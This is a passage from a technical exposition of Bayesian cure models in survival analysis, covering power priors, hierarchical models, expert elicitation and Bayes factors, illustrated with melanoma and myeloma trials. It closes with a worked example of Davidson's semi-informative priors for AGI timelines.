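| Beta(1, 3) | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Uniform | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Beta(3, 1) | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

After one year, the three analysts disagree by 0.35 about the cure fraction, although they share a prior on it and have unlimited data. After 20 years, they disagree by about a fifth as much. Longer follow-up helps because all three priors on timing make it unlikely that a susceptible person will go 20 years without the event. A prior that allowed for much later events would influence the estimate for longer, and without any assumption about timing, π could still be zero.

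An analyst with the third prior may also be overconfident. After one year, the 95% credible interval for π runs from 0.46 to 0.90, while the data are compatible with anything from 0 to 0.90. If the true cure fraction were 0.3, the interval would still exclude it no matter how many more patients were followed for the same single year. Moon and Schorfheide show in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* that this is a general difference between Bayesian and frequentist inference. In large samples, a credible interval can lie strictly inside the set of values that the data allow, while a frequentist confidence set extends slightly beyond that set.

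Reporting the set alongside the posterior shows how much the prior contributes. Gustafson, in *Bayesian inference in partially identified models*, asks whether a distribution over the set is useful when it does not come from the data. For a cure fraction, it can be useful if the prior on timing is based on evidence, such as an earlier trial or clinicians' experience of late relapses. A default prior on λ has no such basis, and the table shows that it can shift the estimated cure fraction as much as a default prior on π would.

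Other evidence can sometimes identify cured patients without long follow-up. *A Bayesian Approach to Causal Cure Models* analyses 293 patients with breathing failure after abdominal surgery, where the event is reintubation or death within 30 days. Patients who leave hospital without either can reasonably count as cured of that risk. Each of them contributes a factor of π to the likelihood instead of π + (1 − π)S_u(t), so the contribution no longer depends on follow-up time. Cancer has no equally clear sign of cure, although a test that reliably detected the last surviving tumour cells would provide one.

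## Informative priors on the cure fraction and how much they decide

Without a reliable sign of cure, an analyst who cannot wait for longer follow-up needs information beyond the trial's event times. This usually comes from an earlier trial, a second outcome in the same patients, or doctors who treat the disease. Any of these sources can improve a poor estimate of the cure fraction, but can also determine what the estimate is.

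### Earlier trials

Ibrahim and Chen devised the power prior in 2000 to control how much an earlier trial counts:

prior ∝ (likelihood of the earlier data)^a0 × initial prior

The effect is easiest to see for an outcome that doctors can observe directly. Suppose 40 of 100 patients in an earlier trial responded to a drug. With a uniform initial prior and a0 = 0.5, the power prior is Beta(21, 31), the same as if 20 of 50 patients had responded.

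Tong used E1673, with its 650 melanoma patients, as history for the 284 in E1684. The model was the promotion-time one, since a flat initial prior would have made the power prior improper in the mixture model. Tong reports coefficients on log θ and not cure fractions, so a negative coefficient means fewer remaining cells and a higher chance of cure. With log-logistic timing, the estimates and 95% intervals were:

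| a0 | Age, per year | Women compared with men | Not fully active compared with fully active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007 (−0.001 to 0.015) | −0.13 (−0.37 to 0.11) | −0.20 (−0.71 to 0.31) |
| 0.14 | 0.009 (0.003 to 0.015) | −0.19 (−0.41 to 0.03) | −0.08 (−0.49 to 0.33) |
| 0.29 | 0.010 (0.004 to 0.016) | −0.23 (−0.43 to −0.03) | 0.00 (−0.35 to 0.35) |
| 1 | 0.012 (0.008 to 0.016) | −0.31 (−0.45 to −0.17) | 0.14 (−0.11 to 0.39) |

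If men have a cure fraction of 0.30, the coefficient of −0.13 gives women 0.35 and the coefficient of −0.31 gives them 0.41.

The estimates for women almost exactly match a weighted average of the estimates from the two trials. E1684 gives −0.13 with a weight of 69 (one over its squared standard error), and the table implies that E1673 alone would give about −0.40 with a weight of 135a0. At a0 = 0.29 the average is (69 × −0.13 + 39 × −0.40)/108 = −0.23, as in the table. The interval excludes zero from a0 = 0.21 upwards, and Tong concludes that age and sex are potentially important for predicting survival. They may well be, but about two-thirds of the −0.23 estimate comes from E1673.

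Borrowing is most useful in the last column. Only 31 patients in E1684 were less than fully active, and in that trial alone they seemed to do better than the fully active patients. Adding 89 such patients from E1673 at full weight reverses the sign of the estimate, which makes more medical sense, though the interval still includes zero.

Tong estimated the intermediate values of a0 rather than fixing them. One analysis gave a0 a Beta(49, 49) prior, which has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, but the estimate was 0.03. The low estimate results from the form of the joint prior and does not mean that the two trials disagreed. The joint prior multiplies the Beta density by E1673's likelihood raised to the power a0. The likelihood of 650 survival times is tiny (Tong's results imply roughly e^(−1,400)), and raising it to a smaller power gives a larger number, which pushes a0 towards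 zero.

The size of the likelihood also depends on the unit of time. Switching from years to months divides the density at each of E1673's 393 deaths by 12, which lowers the log-likelihood by 977. The estimate of 0.03 would then fall to 0.02, and the estimate of 0.29 to about 0.17, though the data are the same. *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) calls this a violation of the likelihood principle, under which multiplying a likelihood by a constant should change nothing. Dividing the power prior by its integral at each value of a0 fixes the problem, because such constants then cancel.

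The corrected version discounts historical data too much. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) considers two trials with log risk ratios of 0.16 and 0.15, each with a standard error of 0.06, and a uniform prior on a0. The posterior for a0 is almost the same as if the two results were identical, but even identical results raise the mean of a0 only from 0.50 to 0.58. For normal estimates like these, the mean cannot exceed 0.60, however precise the estimates are. This is because two trials provide only one comparison, which is little evidence about how similar they are.

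Fixing a0 avoids both problems, and Ibrahim and colleagues recommend it. They analysed E1690, the later melanoma trial, with E1684 as its history, and report how the cure fractions themselves move:

| Outcome and arm | a0 = 0 | a0 = 0.4 | a0 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall survival, observation | 0.50 (0.42 to 0.58) | 0.44 (0.36 to 0.51) | 0.39 (0.32 to 0.46) |
| Overall survival, interferon | 0.50 (0.42 to 0.58) | 0.46 (0.38 to 0.54) | 0.43 (0.36 to 0.50) |
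| Relapse-free survival, observation | 0.32 (0.24 to 0.39) | 0.30 (0.23 to 0.36) | 0.28 (0.23 to 0.33) |
| Relapse-free survival, interferon | 0.41 (0.32 to 0.49) | 0.40 (0.33 to 0.46) | 0.39 (0.33 to 0.44) |

For overall survival under observation, the choice of a0, the weight given to E1684, changes the estimated cure fraction by 0.11, more than the distance from the estimate to either end of its interval. The choice matters less for relapse, because the two trials agreed better, but it still affects whether the interval for the hazard ratio includes 1. The ratio of relapse hazards, observation over interferon, was 1.29 (interval 0.98 to 1.63) when E1684 had no weight and 1.32 (interval 1.04 to 1.62) at a0 = 0.4.

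Whether E1684 should get this much weight is debatable. Ibrahim and colleagues call the two trials compatible because their patients had similar characteristics and their intervals overlap. But the separate estimates of the cure fraction for overall survival under observation were 0.25 and 0.49, about 2.5 standard errors apart. One explanation they offer is that patients in the observation arm of E1690 received other treatments after relapsing, which would make E1684 a poor guide to that arm.

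They chose a0 = 0.4 because it gave the best fit on two measures, and it remained the best after they removed the most influential patients. But an interval computed at a0 = 0.4 treats that value as known. According to *Augmenting Treatment Arms With External Data Through Propensity‐Score Weighted Power Priors*, it is unclear how to choose the power.

Borrowing can also increase false positives. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* gives the example of a trial in children that must show a response rate above 20%, where an earlier trial in adults had a rate of 30%. Counting the adults at half weight raises the probability of success for every possible result in the children. This has much the same effect as lowering the threshold, and if the false positive rate must stay the same, the gain in power typically disappears.

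### Progression and death in the same trial

Cancer trials often record progression as well as death. Cancer usually progresses before a patient dies of it, so the progression curve flattens first, and its plateau may indicate where the survival curve will level off. Green, Kurt and colleagues (2025) built a model on this idea in *A Bayesian hierarchical mixture cure modelling framework to utilize multiple survival datasets*.

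For each treatment, the model has one cure fraction for progression-free survival, where the event is progression or death, and another for overall survival. Their logits come from a common normal distribution:

logit(π for each outcome) ~ Normal(ν, σ²)

Here ν is the logit of a shared cure fraction, and σ determines how much information the two outcomes share. If σ is zero, the two cure fractions are equal, and if it is very large, the outcomes provide almost no information about each other. With only two outcomes, the data provide only a little information about σ, so its prior matters a great deal.

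The model also accounts for deaths from other causes among cured patients. It multiplies the usual mixture by background survival from World Health Organization life tables for the patient's age, sex and country, so a "cured" patient has the same risk of death as the matching general population. For uncured patients, the model treats time to progression and time to death separately, and assumes that neither depends on which drug they received.

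The data come from CheckMate 067, in which 945 patients with advanced melanoma that surgeons could not remove received ipilimumab, nivolumab or both. These drugs help the immune system attack tumours. Earlier analysts fitted the two outcomes separately with several timing distributions, which gave the ranges below. The last two columns show the cure fractions implied by the mean survival times Green and colleagues report for their hierarchical model. For example, for overall survival on ipilimumab, mean survival within 60 months was 58.2 months for cured patients, 20.6 for uncured patients and 28.7 for the whole arm, so π is about (28.7 − 20.6)/(58.2 − 20.6) = 0.22.

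| Treatment | Separate, progression | Separate, death | Hierarchical, progression | Hierarchical, death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipilimumab | 0.09–0.13 | 0.16–0.26 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Nivolumab | 0.29–0.33 | 0.38–0.46 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Both | 0.38–0.40 | 0.49–0.54 | 0.41 | 0.51 |

With all 60 months of data, Green and colleagues found no noticeable difference between hierarchical and separate models. The hierarchical model is meant for earlier decisions, so they also cut the data at 12 and 30 months, censoring everyone still event-free at that point. At 12 months, about half the patients on the combination had progressed or died, but most patients in every arm were still alive.

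When they fitted overall survival separately at 12 months, exponential timing gave cure fractions that were too low in all three arms, and log-normal timing gave ones that were too high. Nobody could have known at that point which to believe. The exponential hierarchical model did much better, with 12-month estimates for death that were already close to the 60-month ones and intervals narrower than those of the separate model. The log-normal hierarchical model still overestimated the cure fraction at the early cuts because it put the mean survival of uncured patients at 6.6 months, against 20.6 for the exponential version. If uncured patients die that fast, most people alive at a year must be cured.

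Green and colleagues used a different prior on σ at 12 months than at the later cuts. For the later cuts it was half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.5, which has a mean of 2.0. At 12 months it was an exponential distribution with rate 55, which has a mean of 0.018. With σ that small, the cure fractions for progression and death on ipilimumab would typically differ by less than half a percentage point. The full data put them about 12 points apart, presumably because some patients whose cancer progresses survive for years on other treatments. The 12-month fit therefore nearly assumed that the two fractions were equal, which later proved false. The hierarchical model's results were stable across the cuts, but comparing them partly means comparing different priors.

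### How weak is Normal(−0.1, 0.2)?

The prior on the shared cure fraction raises a further question. Green and colleagues give its logit a Normal(−0.1, 0.2) prior, which they call relatively weak, and they state that it leaves about a 10% chance of a cure fraction above 0.6 and a 1% chance of one above 0.7. The second number could be a variance or a standard deviation:

| If 0.2 is the | Median of π | 95% prior interval | Chance that π exceeds 0.6 | Chance that π exceeds 0.7 |
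|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.475 | 0.27 to 0.68 | 13% | 1.7% |
| Standard deviation | 0.475 | 0.38 to 0.57 | 0.6% | 0.0001% |

Only the variance comes near the stated chances. (Anyone reusing this prior should take care. The program Green and colleagues used, Stan, expects a standard deviation in that position, and in their own simulation study a prior written Normal(0, 0.7) has its stated range only if 0.7 is a standard deviation.)

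Even if 0.2 is a variance, the prior is not especially weak. It carries about as much information as knowing for certain whether each of 20 patients was cured, and after 12 months the trial could not show whether anyone still alive was cured. The prior is also narrower than the one the simulation study calls weak, which ranges from 0.2 to 0.8.

The prior's median of 0.475 is within about 0.05 of the final cure fractions for overall survival with nivolumab and with the combination. The prior alone would have given good estimates for these two arms, so their early accuracy is little evidence for borrowing between outcomes. Ipilimumab is a harder test because the prior gives less than a 2% chance to a cure fraction below 0.26, the top of the range from the separate analyses of death, and about a 3 in 100,000 chance to one below 0.13, the top of the range for progression. The model still did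 well on overall survival in that arm, where the upward effect of the prior and the downward effect of the progression data may have partly offset each other.

### What the simulation study found

Green and colleagues also simulated 32 scenarios, each 1,000 times, with 3 or 10 outcomes and 10 or 100 patients. Each prior was either informative or weak. The true cure fraction was about 0.27, judging by the relative errors in the results, although the text gives 0.2. The table averages their results for the cure fraction over the eight scenarios of each kind. Coverage is the share of 95% intervals that contained the true value.

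| Prior on timing | Prior on π | Bias, hierarchical | Bias, separate | Coverage, hierarchical | Coverage, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | Informative | 0.00 | 0.00 | 98% | 90% |
| Informative | Weak | 0.03 | 0.08 | 95% | 94% |
| Weak | Informative | 0.08 | 0.01 | 68% | 81% |
| Weak | Weak | 0.16 | 0.17 | 31% | 47% |

The hierarchical model helps most when the analyst knows how quickly uncured patients have the event but not how many patients are cured. Green and colleagues consider this situation realistic for a new drug against a well-understood disease. With a weak prior on timing, both models did badly, and borrowing usually made the intervals less reliable.

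The two lower rows, however, may make weak priors look worse than they are. As printed, the weak prior on the shape of the Weibull timing distribution is Gamma(1000, 100), with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.3, while the true shape was 1. If Green and colleagues ran it that way, those rows show the effect of a confident but wrong prior on timing. With an informative prior on π in the third row, the separate model had almost no bias, but in the hierarchical model the wrong timing distorted the cure fraction.

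### Asking experts about survival

A new kind of treatment may have no earlier trial to borrow from and no second outcome that settles early, but doctors may still have a fair idea of how long such patients live. Analysts usually draw on this knowledge informally, by showing one or two specialists a set of extrapolated survival curves and asking which looks right. This approach is prone to bias and doesn't record how sure the specialists were.

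Ayers, Cope and colleagues (2022), in *Structured expert elicitation to inform long-term survival extrapolations using alternative parametric distributions*, followed a formal procedure, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework. Their example was a treatment for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in which doctors engineer a patient's own immune cells to attack the tumour (CAR T therapy). The trial, KarMMa, had a single arm and a median follow-up of 13.3 months. Six specialists took part, and the procedure ran as follows:

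1. Each specialist read the same dossier of evidence and saw the trial's survival curve.
2. For survival at 3, 5 and 10 years, each gave the lowest and highest plausible values and only then the most likely one. Asking for the limits first discourages people from settling on a number and drawing a narrow range around it.
3. The group met, saw everyone's answers without names, and discussed the differences.
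4. The group agreed on limits and a most likely value for each time, from the point of view of a rational and impartial observer.

The individual specialists' most likely values ranged from 25% to 35% at three years, from 5% to 20% at five and from 0% to 5% at ten.

Ayers and colleagues turned each agreed range into a normal distribution, cut off at 0 and 1, with the limits as its 1st and 99th percentiles. Limits of 20% and 40%, for example, give a standard deviation of 0.20/4.65 = 0.043. The analysis then multiplies three things:

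posterior ∝ likelihood of the trial data × (density of each expert value, centred on the model's survival at that time) × prior on the parameters

An expert's survival estimate works like an extra observation of the survival curve. A model whose ten-year survival is far from the experts' estimate loses posterior probability, and loses more if the experts were confident.

They fitted seven timing distributions, none with a cure fraction. These are the ranges across the seven point estimates:

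| Survival at | Trial data alone | Trial data and experts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 11–39% | 29–33% |
| 5 years | 0–25% | 5–17% |
| 10 years | 0–11% | 0–6% |

On the trial data alone, the seven models fitted almost equally well. The Gompertz model fitted best, but it predicted far fewer survivors than the experts did because it extrapolated a drop at the very end of the trial's curve. Adding the experts' predictions favoured the Weibull and gamma models. The log-normal model could match those predictions only by falling below the observed curve during the trial, which is a good reason to reject it.

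Experts are asked about survival rather than a model's parameters because a doctor can picture a hundred patients and say how many will be alive in five years, and the answer constrains every model. If someone expects 30% of patients to be alive at three years and 10% at five, the Weibull distribution that fits those beliefs has a shape of 1.27 and a scale of 2.6 years, but doctors don't think in those terms. Questions about parameters would also have to change with the model, since the shape parameter of a Weibull means nothing in a log-normal model.

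Experts' estimates of survival at late times are especially useful for a cure model, because the cure fraction π cannot exceed survival at any time. Experts who expect at most 5% of patients to be alive at ten years are limiting the cure fraction for overall survival to at most 0.05. If they expect nearly the same survival at five and ten years, they are describing a plateau in the survival curve.

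The specialists saw the trial's curve before they answered, so their estimates partly repeat the trial data, yet the formula multiplies the two as if they were independent evidence. This flaw is hard to remove. Ayers and colleagues recognise the dependence. They also note that the experts' weight isn't tied to the size of the trial, and suggest a parameter to raise or lower it, but that parameter would pose the same difficulty as a0. The narrower ranges in the table show only that the models' estimates are closer together when they share an input. Later follow-up would be needed to show whether the six specialists were right.

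### Testing whether anyone is cured

The priors so far all assume that some patients are cured. For a disease like advanced myeloma, it is reasonable to doubt this. A continuous prior on π cannot express that doubt, because it gives probability zero to π = 0. The solution is to put a lump of prior probability, say one half, at π = 0 and spread the rest over positive values. Here π = 0 can stand for any cure fraction too small to matter.

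The data then change the odds between the two possibilities by the Bayes factor, which is the likelihood averaged over the prior on positive π, divided by the likelihood at π = 0. For the five patients used earlier, with half of susceptible people dying within two years, dividing the likelihood by its value at π = 0 gives

(1 − π)²(1 + π)(1 + 7π)².

The average of this over a uniform prior is exactly 4.5. Even odds that a cured group exists become 4.5 to 1, which leaves an 18% probability that nobody is cured. Other priors on positive π give different answers from the same data:

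| Prior on π if a cured group exists | Bayes factor for a cured group | Posterior probability that nobody is cured |
|---|---|---|
| Normal on the logit, mean −0.1, variance 0.2 | 7.1 | 12% |
| Uniform | 4.5 | 18% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 3.4 | 23% |
| Normal on the logit, standard deviation 10 | 1.3 | 43% |
| Normal on the logit, standard deviation 100 | 0.58 | 63% |

With the widest prior, the data seem to count against a cured group, although the likelihood peaks at π = 0.48. As the standard deviation grows, the prior concentrates near π = 0 and π = 1, and the Bayes factor approaches 0.5 because only the half near zero is compatible with the deaths. A flat prior gives no usable Bayes factor because its total mass is infinite, which makes its scale arbitrary.

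*Informed Bayesian survival analysis* (2021), which tests treatment effects in the same way, points out that the priors on the parameters in effect specify the hypothesis being tested. "Some patients are cured" is therefore too vague to test without a prior on the cured share. That prior could be uniform from 0 to 1, or it could put most of its probability between 0.27 and 0.68.

The factor of 4.5 also depends on knowing the timing. If the timing is unknown, these five patients provide almost no evidence of a cured group.

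The standard non-Bayesian test, by Maller and Zhou, needs no prior on π. As Mudunkotuwa and colleagues explain it, the test checks whether the share of patients who have had the event by the end of the Kaplan–Meier curve is too far below 1 to be due to chance. In the leukaemia arm discussed earlier, the share was 0.673, well below the critical values, so they concluded that a cured group exists. The test can reject the hypothesis that there is no cured group but cannot provide evidence for that hypothesis, whereas a Bayes factor can do either. Maller and Zhou's test also has to be paired with one of the tests for sufficient follow-up described earlier.

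### Decisions on drug funding

Health agencies have the best reason to use informative priors. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises on drug funding in England, compares a drug's cost with its benefit over a patient's whole life. This requires mean survival, which depends on the part of the survival curve beyond the trial's follow-up. Ayers and colleagues cite a trial for which the estimated mean was 1.2 years with a Weibull model, 2.1 with a log-logistic model, 3.3 with a flexible curve and 11.2 with a Weibull mixture. For CheckMate 067, Green and colleagues cite a cost-effectiveness analysis by Lee (2019) in which adding 36-month overall survival data raised the estimated benefit by more than one year of healthy life in both arms it compared.

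An agency in this position cannot avoid assumptions, because if it doesn't state a prior on π, its estimate of π will depend on the assumed timing distribution instead. Others can at least dispute a stated prior. The prior can also be sceptical, and Green and colleagues suggest that regulators may value a model that stops them from taking early cure rates at face value.

The objection to informative priors is that they can determine the answer. The next table uses the earlier study, in which 10% of patients have the event within a year, and again assumes an unlimited number of patients and an analyst who sees only the number of events. It gives the posterior mean of π for three priors on the cure fraction, combined with the three earlier priors on q, the share of susceptible people who have the event in the first year. Both normal priors are on the logit scale, with a variance of 0.2.

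| Prior on π | q from Beta(1, 3) | q uniform | q from Beta(3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Normal, median 0.475 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Normal, median 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

The uniform prior gives the same estimates as before, which depend heavily on the prior on timing. The informative priors nearly remove that dependence, so an analyst who varied only the prior on timing would call the result robust. But each estimate stays close to the center of its informative prior, even with unlimited data. If cured patients live another 30 years on average and the others live two, the estimates in the middle column imply a mean survival of about 16 years under one informative prior and 8 under the other.

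The people who choose the prior may have an interest in the result. The CheckMate 067 analysis had five authors, two of whom worked for Bristol Myers Squibb, which sells both drugs, and held stock in it. However, the analysis used the same prior for all three arms. This pulls their estimates together and would tend to understate the advantage of the combination over ipilimumab alone, so the prior does not obviously favour the company's newer treatment. An agency should still want priors from people with no stake in the price, or at least a second analysis with a sceptical prior.

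### Reporting sensitivity

A sensitivity analysis is informative only if it varies the assumptions that matter. Ibrahim and colleagues changed the initial prior, for instance by reducing the variance of the coefficients from 10 to 2, and at a0 = 0.4 the hazard ratio for death stayed at 1.08. Tong held a0 at 0.29, tried five pairs of priors on the timing parameters and found almost no change in the coefficients. Both results suggest that these minor choices have little effect. But Ibrahim and colleagues also rightly report that changing a0 itself moved the cure fraction under observation from 0.50 to 0.39.

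*Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* suggests repeating the analysis at several fixed values of a0. These should include 0, which gives the result from the current trial alone, and 1. *On the normalized power prior* (2020) uses the behaviour of the normalising integral to guide the choice of values. The same approach suits a hierarchical model, where the analysis is repeated at fixed values of σ from zero upwards, and expert opinion, where it is repeated with the experts' standard deviations doubled and halved.

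Some other habits would make published analyses easier to judge:

- Give the prior as a range of cure fractions, and say whether the second number in a normal prior is a variance or a standard deviation.
- Vary the priors on π and on timing together, as in the table above, because varying either alone can hide the effect of the other.
- Keep the prior the same at every data cut, or show the results of both priors at the cut where it changes.
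- Choose the prior before seeing the results. Ibrahim and colleagues concede that they analysed E1690 after its conflict with E1684 was known, and that the trial's protocol would have been a better place to specify the method.

Reporting the cure fraction at which the decision would change also helps. Suppose a drug is worth its price only if mean survival exceeds 12 years. With the survival times assumed above, π must then exceed 0.36. Under the prior with a median of 0.475, the probability that π exceeds 0.36 is 86% before the trial enrols anyone. If q has a uniform prior, following unlimited patients for one year raises that probability to 90%. Under the prior with a median of 0.2, the same follow-up raises it from 4% to 5%.

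## Updating the probability that a single event will never happen

Analysts can weigh patients' observed relapses against the prior. If an event can happen only once and has not happened yet, they have no observed occurrences to weigh, and their dataset is a single unit censored today.

The cure model still applies. Here π is the probability that the event never happens, and S_u(t) is the probability that an event which is going to happen would still lie ahead at time t. The formula for a censored patient's chance of being cured, rewritten in odds, becomes

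odds of never at time t = prior odds of never × 1/S_u(t)

If the latency distribution gave the event a 20% chance of happening by now, S_u(t) is 0.8 and the odds that it never will happen rise by a factor of 1.25. A prior probability of 10% rises to 12%, and one of 50% rises to 56%. The odds double only when the waiting time reaches the median of the latency distribution.

The size of the update therefore depends entirely on the prior for timing. Suppose two people both start with a 10% probability that the event will never happen. The first believed that if the event was ever going to happen, there was a 5% chance it would have happened by now, so their probability rises to 10.5%. The second put that chance at 95%, so theirs rises to 69%. Both have seen the same thing, and waiting longer will never show which of them was right about timing.

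### Only the mean of π matters

With five patients, the shape of the prior on π made a large difference. With one unit it makes none, provided that the prior on π is independent of the prior on timing, as it usually is in the mixture model. The likelihood π + (1 − π)S_u(t) is a straight line in π, so averaging it over the prior just replaces π with its prior mean m:

P(never | no event by t) = m / (m + (1 − m)S_u(t))

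A uniform prior on π has a mean of 1/2, so anyone who adopts it as a neutral starting point assigns a 50% probability to the event never happening, whether the event is a volcano's next eruption or a proof of some conjecture. Jeffreys' prior has the same mean, as do Beta(0.01, 0.01) and every normal prior on the logit centred at zero, however wide. These priors gave posterior means between 0.07 and 0.47 for the five patients, but for a single unit with S_u(t) = 0.8 they all give a 56% probability that the event will never happen.

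The width of the prior doesn't affect the update because it describes uncertainty about a share of a population, and a single event has no population. It is simpler to state the probability that the event will never happen directly.

In the promotion-time model, the shape of the prior on π matters a little, because θ affects timing as well as the cure fraction. Suppose F(t) = 0.5 and the event has not happened by time t. If π is known to be 0.5, the probability that the event will never happen rises from 50% to 71%. Under a uniform prior on π, it rises from 50% to 75%, because that prior includes large values of θ, which make early events likely.

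### Flat priors with no events

A flat prior fails in both models when nobody has had the event. In the mixture model, the likelihood for one unit levels off at S_u(t) in the left tail and at 1 in the right, so the posterior has infinite mass in both tails.

Truncating the prior gives an answer that depends on the limits. With S_u(t) = 0.8, a uniform prior on logits from −10 to 10 gives a 56% probability that the event will never happen. Limits of −10 and 20 give 71%, and limits of −20 and 10 give 38%. Checking the prior by widening it can mislead, because limits of −1,000 and 1,000 also give 56%, which makes the estimate look stable even though the posterior it is supposed to approximate does not exist.

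In the promotion-time model, the flat prior on log θ fails only in the tail near θ = 0, where the event never happens. Suppose F(t) = 0.2 and the prior is cut off at some smallest value of θ. The probability that the event never happens is 80% if the cutoff is 0.001, 89% if it is 10⁻⁶ and 93% if it is 10⁻¹⁰. As the cutoff goes to zero, this probability goes to 100%, so almost no evidence makes the analyst certain that the event will never happen.

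More units do not help if none of them has had the event. A thousand event-free units leave the same tails infinite.

### Why a constant yearly chance rules out never

Forecasters often use a different model for a single event, with a constant but unknown chance p of the event happening each year and a continuous prior on p. For any p above zero, the chance of n years without the event is (1 − p)^n, which goes to zero as n grows. Only p = 0 allows the event never to happen, and a continuous prior gives that single point zero probability. The probability that the event never happens therefore starts at zero and stays there, however many years pass without it.

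With a uniform prior on p, the chance of n event-free years is 1/(n + 1). After n such years, the chance of the event in the next one is 1/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. The yearly chances, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, fall too slowly to leave any probability that the event never happens.

One way to give a positive probability to the event never happening is to put a lump of prior probability at p = 0, like the lump used earlier to test whether anyone is cured. This suits an event that might be impossible from the start. The other way is to let the yearly chance fall toward zero fast enough, which suits an event that people might stop trying to bring about. If the chances were 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the probability that the event never happens would be exactly 1/2. In continuous time, the hazard must have a finite total over all future time, and the probability is then exp(−total).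 The promotion-time model meets this condition because its hazard θf(t) integrates to θ.

Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys made the same point about scientific laws around 1920. Under a uniform prior, after 1,000 cases that all obey a law, the probability that the next 1,000 will also obey it is about one half. The probability is 0.1% for the next million cases and zero for all future cases, so no amount of evidence could make anyone believe that a law has no exceptions. They concluded that such a law needs a positive prior probability. The claim that an event will never happen is a law of this kind, and each year without the event is a case that obeys it.

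### Davidson's model of AGI

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, applies a lump of this kind to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. He deliberately leaves out how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving. Instead, he works out what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field, and had since learned only what resources were going into research and that AGI had not arrived. The model is useful here as a worked calculation, not as a current forecast.

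In the simplest version, each calendar year after 1956 is a trial with the same unknown chance p of producing AGI. Laplace's rule would give a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years, which Davidson rejects as absurd for an ambitious research project. Davidson instead uses a Beta(1, b) prior on p, which is equivalent to having seen one success and b failures before the real trials began. Davidson calls these virtual successes and virtual failures. The prior's mean, 1/(1 + b), is the first-trial probability, or the chance of success in the first year. A first-trial probability of 1/300 means b = 299.

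After j − 1 failures, the chance that trial j also fails is (b + j − 1)/(b + j). In the product of these chances, each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves

P(no success in n trials) = b/(b + n)

By the end of 2020 there had been 64 trials. If AGI is possible and the first-trial probability is 1/300, the chance that all 64 fail is S_u(t) = 299/363, or 0.82. An initial weight of 20% on "impossible" corresponds to odds of 0.25. The 64 failures multiply these odds by 363/299, which raises them to 0.30, a weight of 23%.

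The weight has to change in this way as failures accumulate. Davidson shows why with a button that is equally likely to never make a sound or to make one on half of all presses. Someone who kept those odds fixed would give each press a 25% chance of a sound, and so put the chance of three silent presses at 0.75³, or 42%. But that chance must be at least 50%, because they are 50% sure that the button never sounds. Updating removes the contradiction by raising the probability that the button never sounds to 67% after one silent press, 80% after two and 89% after three.

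Here are Davidson's results for a range of first-trial probabilities, with a column added for the chance of 64 failures:

| First-trial probability | Chance of 64 failures if AGI is possible | Weight on "impossible" in 2020, from 20% | AGI by 2036, no weight on "impossible" | AGI by 2036, 20% initial weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 94% | 21% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 1/300 | 82% | 23% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
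| 1/200 | 76% | 25% | 5.7% | 4.3% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 29% | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| 1/50 | 43% | 37% | 12% | 7.9% |
| 1/20 | 23% | 52% | 16% | 7.7% |
| 1/10 | 12% | 67% | 18% | 5.9% |

Davidson prefers values between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as the central one. The main argument is that serious scientific fields often reach their central aims. Davidson lists 11 examples with a median time to completion of 75 years, and allows for the failures that such a list leaves out. At 1/300, the chance of AGI within the first 100 years of effort is 25%. A different comparison, with notable mathematical conjectures, suggests a chance of about 1/170 a year, but Davidson considers it the least relevant. (An explainer, Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), gives the preferred first-trial probability as 4%. That is the forecast for 2036 which results from 1/300.)

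At 1/300, the years of failure are weak evidence. The weight on "impossible" would rise from 20% to 50% only once S_u fell to 0.25, which takes 897 failed trials and would happen in 2853. At 1/10, it takes 27 failed trials, and the weight would have reached 50% in 1983.

### Why more initial optimism can lower the forecast

In the last column of the table, the forecast rises as the first-trial probability increases to 1/50, then falls. Someone who thought in 1956 that AGI would be easy, if possible at all, ends up giving it a lower chance of arriving by 2036 than someone who thought it would be hard.

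If AGI is possible, a higher first-trial probability raises the chance of success in each coming year. But it also makes 64 failures less likely if AGI is possible, so those failures become stronger evidence that AGI is impossible. Raising the first-trial probability from 1/50 to 1/10 increases the forecast that assumes AGI is possible from 12% to 18%, a factor of about 1.5. It also cuts the probability that AGI is possible from 63% to 33%, a factor of nearly two, so the overall forecast falls.

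The turning point has an exact location. Seen from 1956, the chance that AGI arrives in trials 65 to 80 is 0.8 × (b/(b + 64) − b/(b + 80)). Dividing this by the chance that it has not arrived by 2020, which is 0.2 + 0.8b/(b + 64), gives

P(AGI by 2036) = 12.8b / ((b + 80)(b + 12.8))

With yearly trials from 1956, one virtual success and a prior probability of 20% on "impossible", the forecast is highest at b = 32, the square root of 80 × 12.8. The first-trial probability is then 1/33 and the forecast is 8.2%. Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2 gives a forecast of only 1.1%, because the weight on "impossible" has reached 94% by the time of the forecast.

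Without the lump of prior probability on "impossible", the forecast keeps rising with the first-trial probability. A lump of 1%, instead of 20%, is enough to cause the reversal. The forecast then peaks at about 17%, when the first-trial probability is near 1/8, and falls as that probability rises further.

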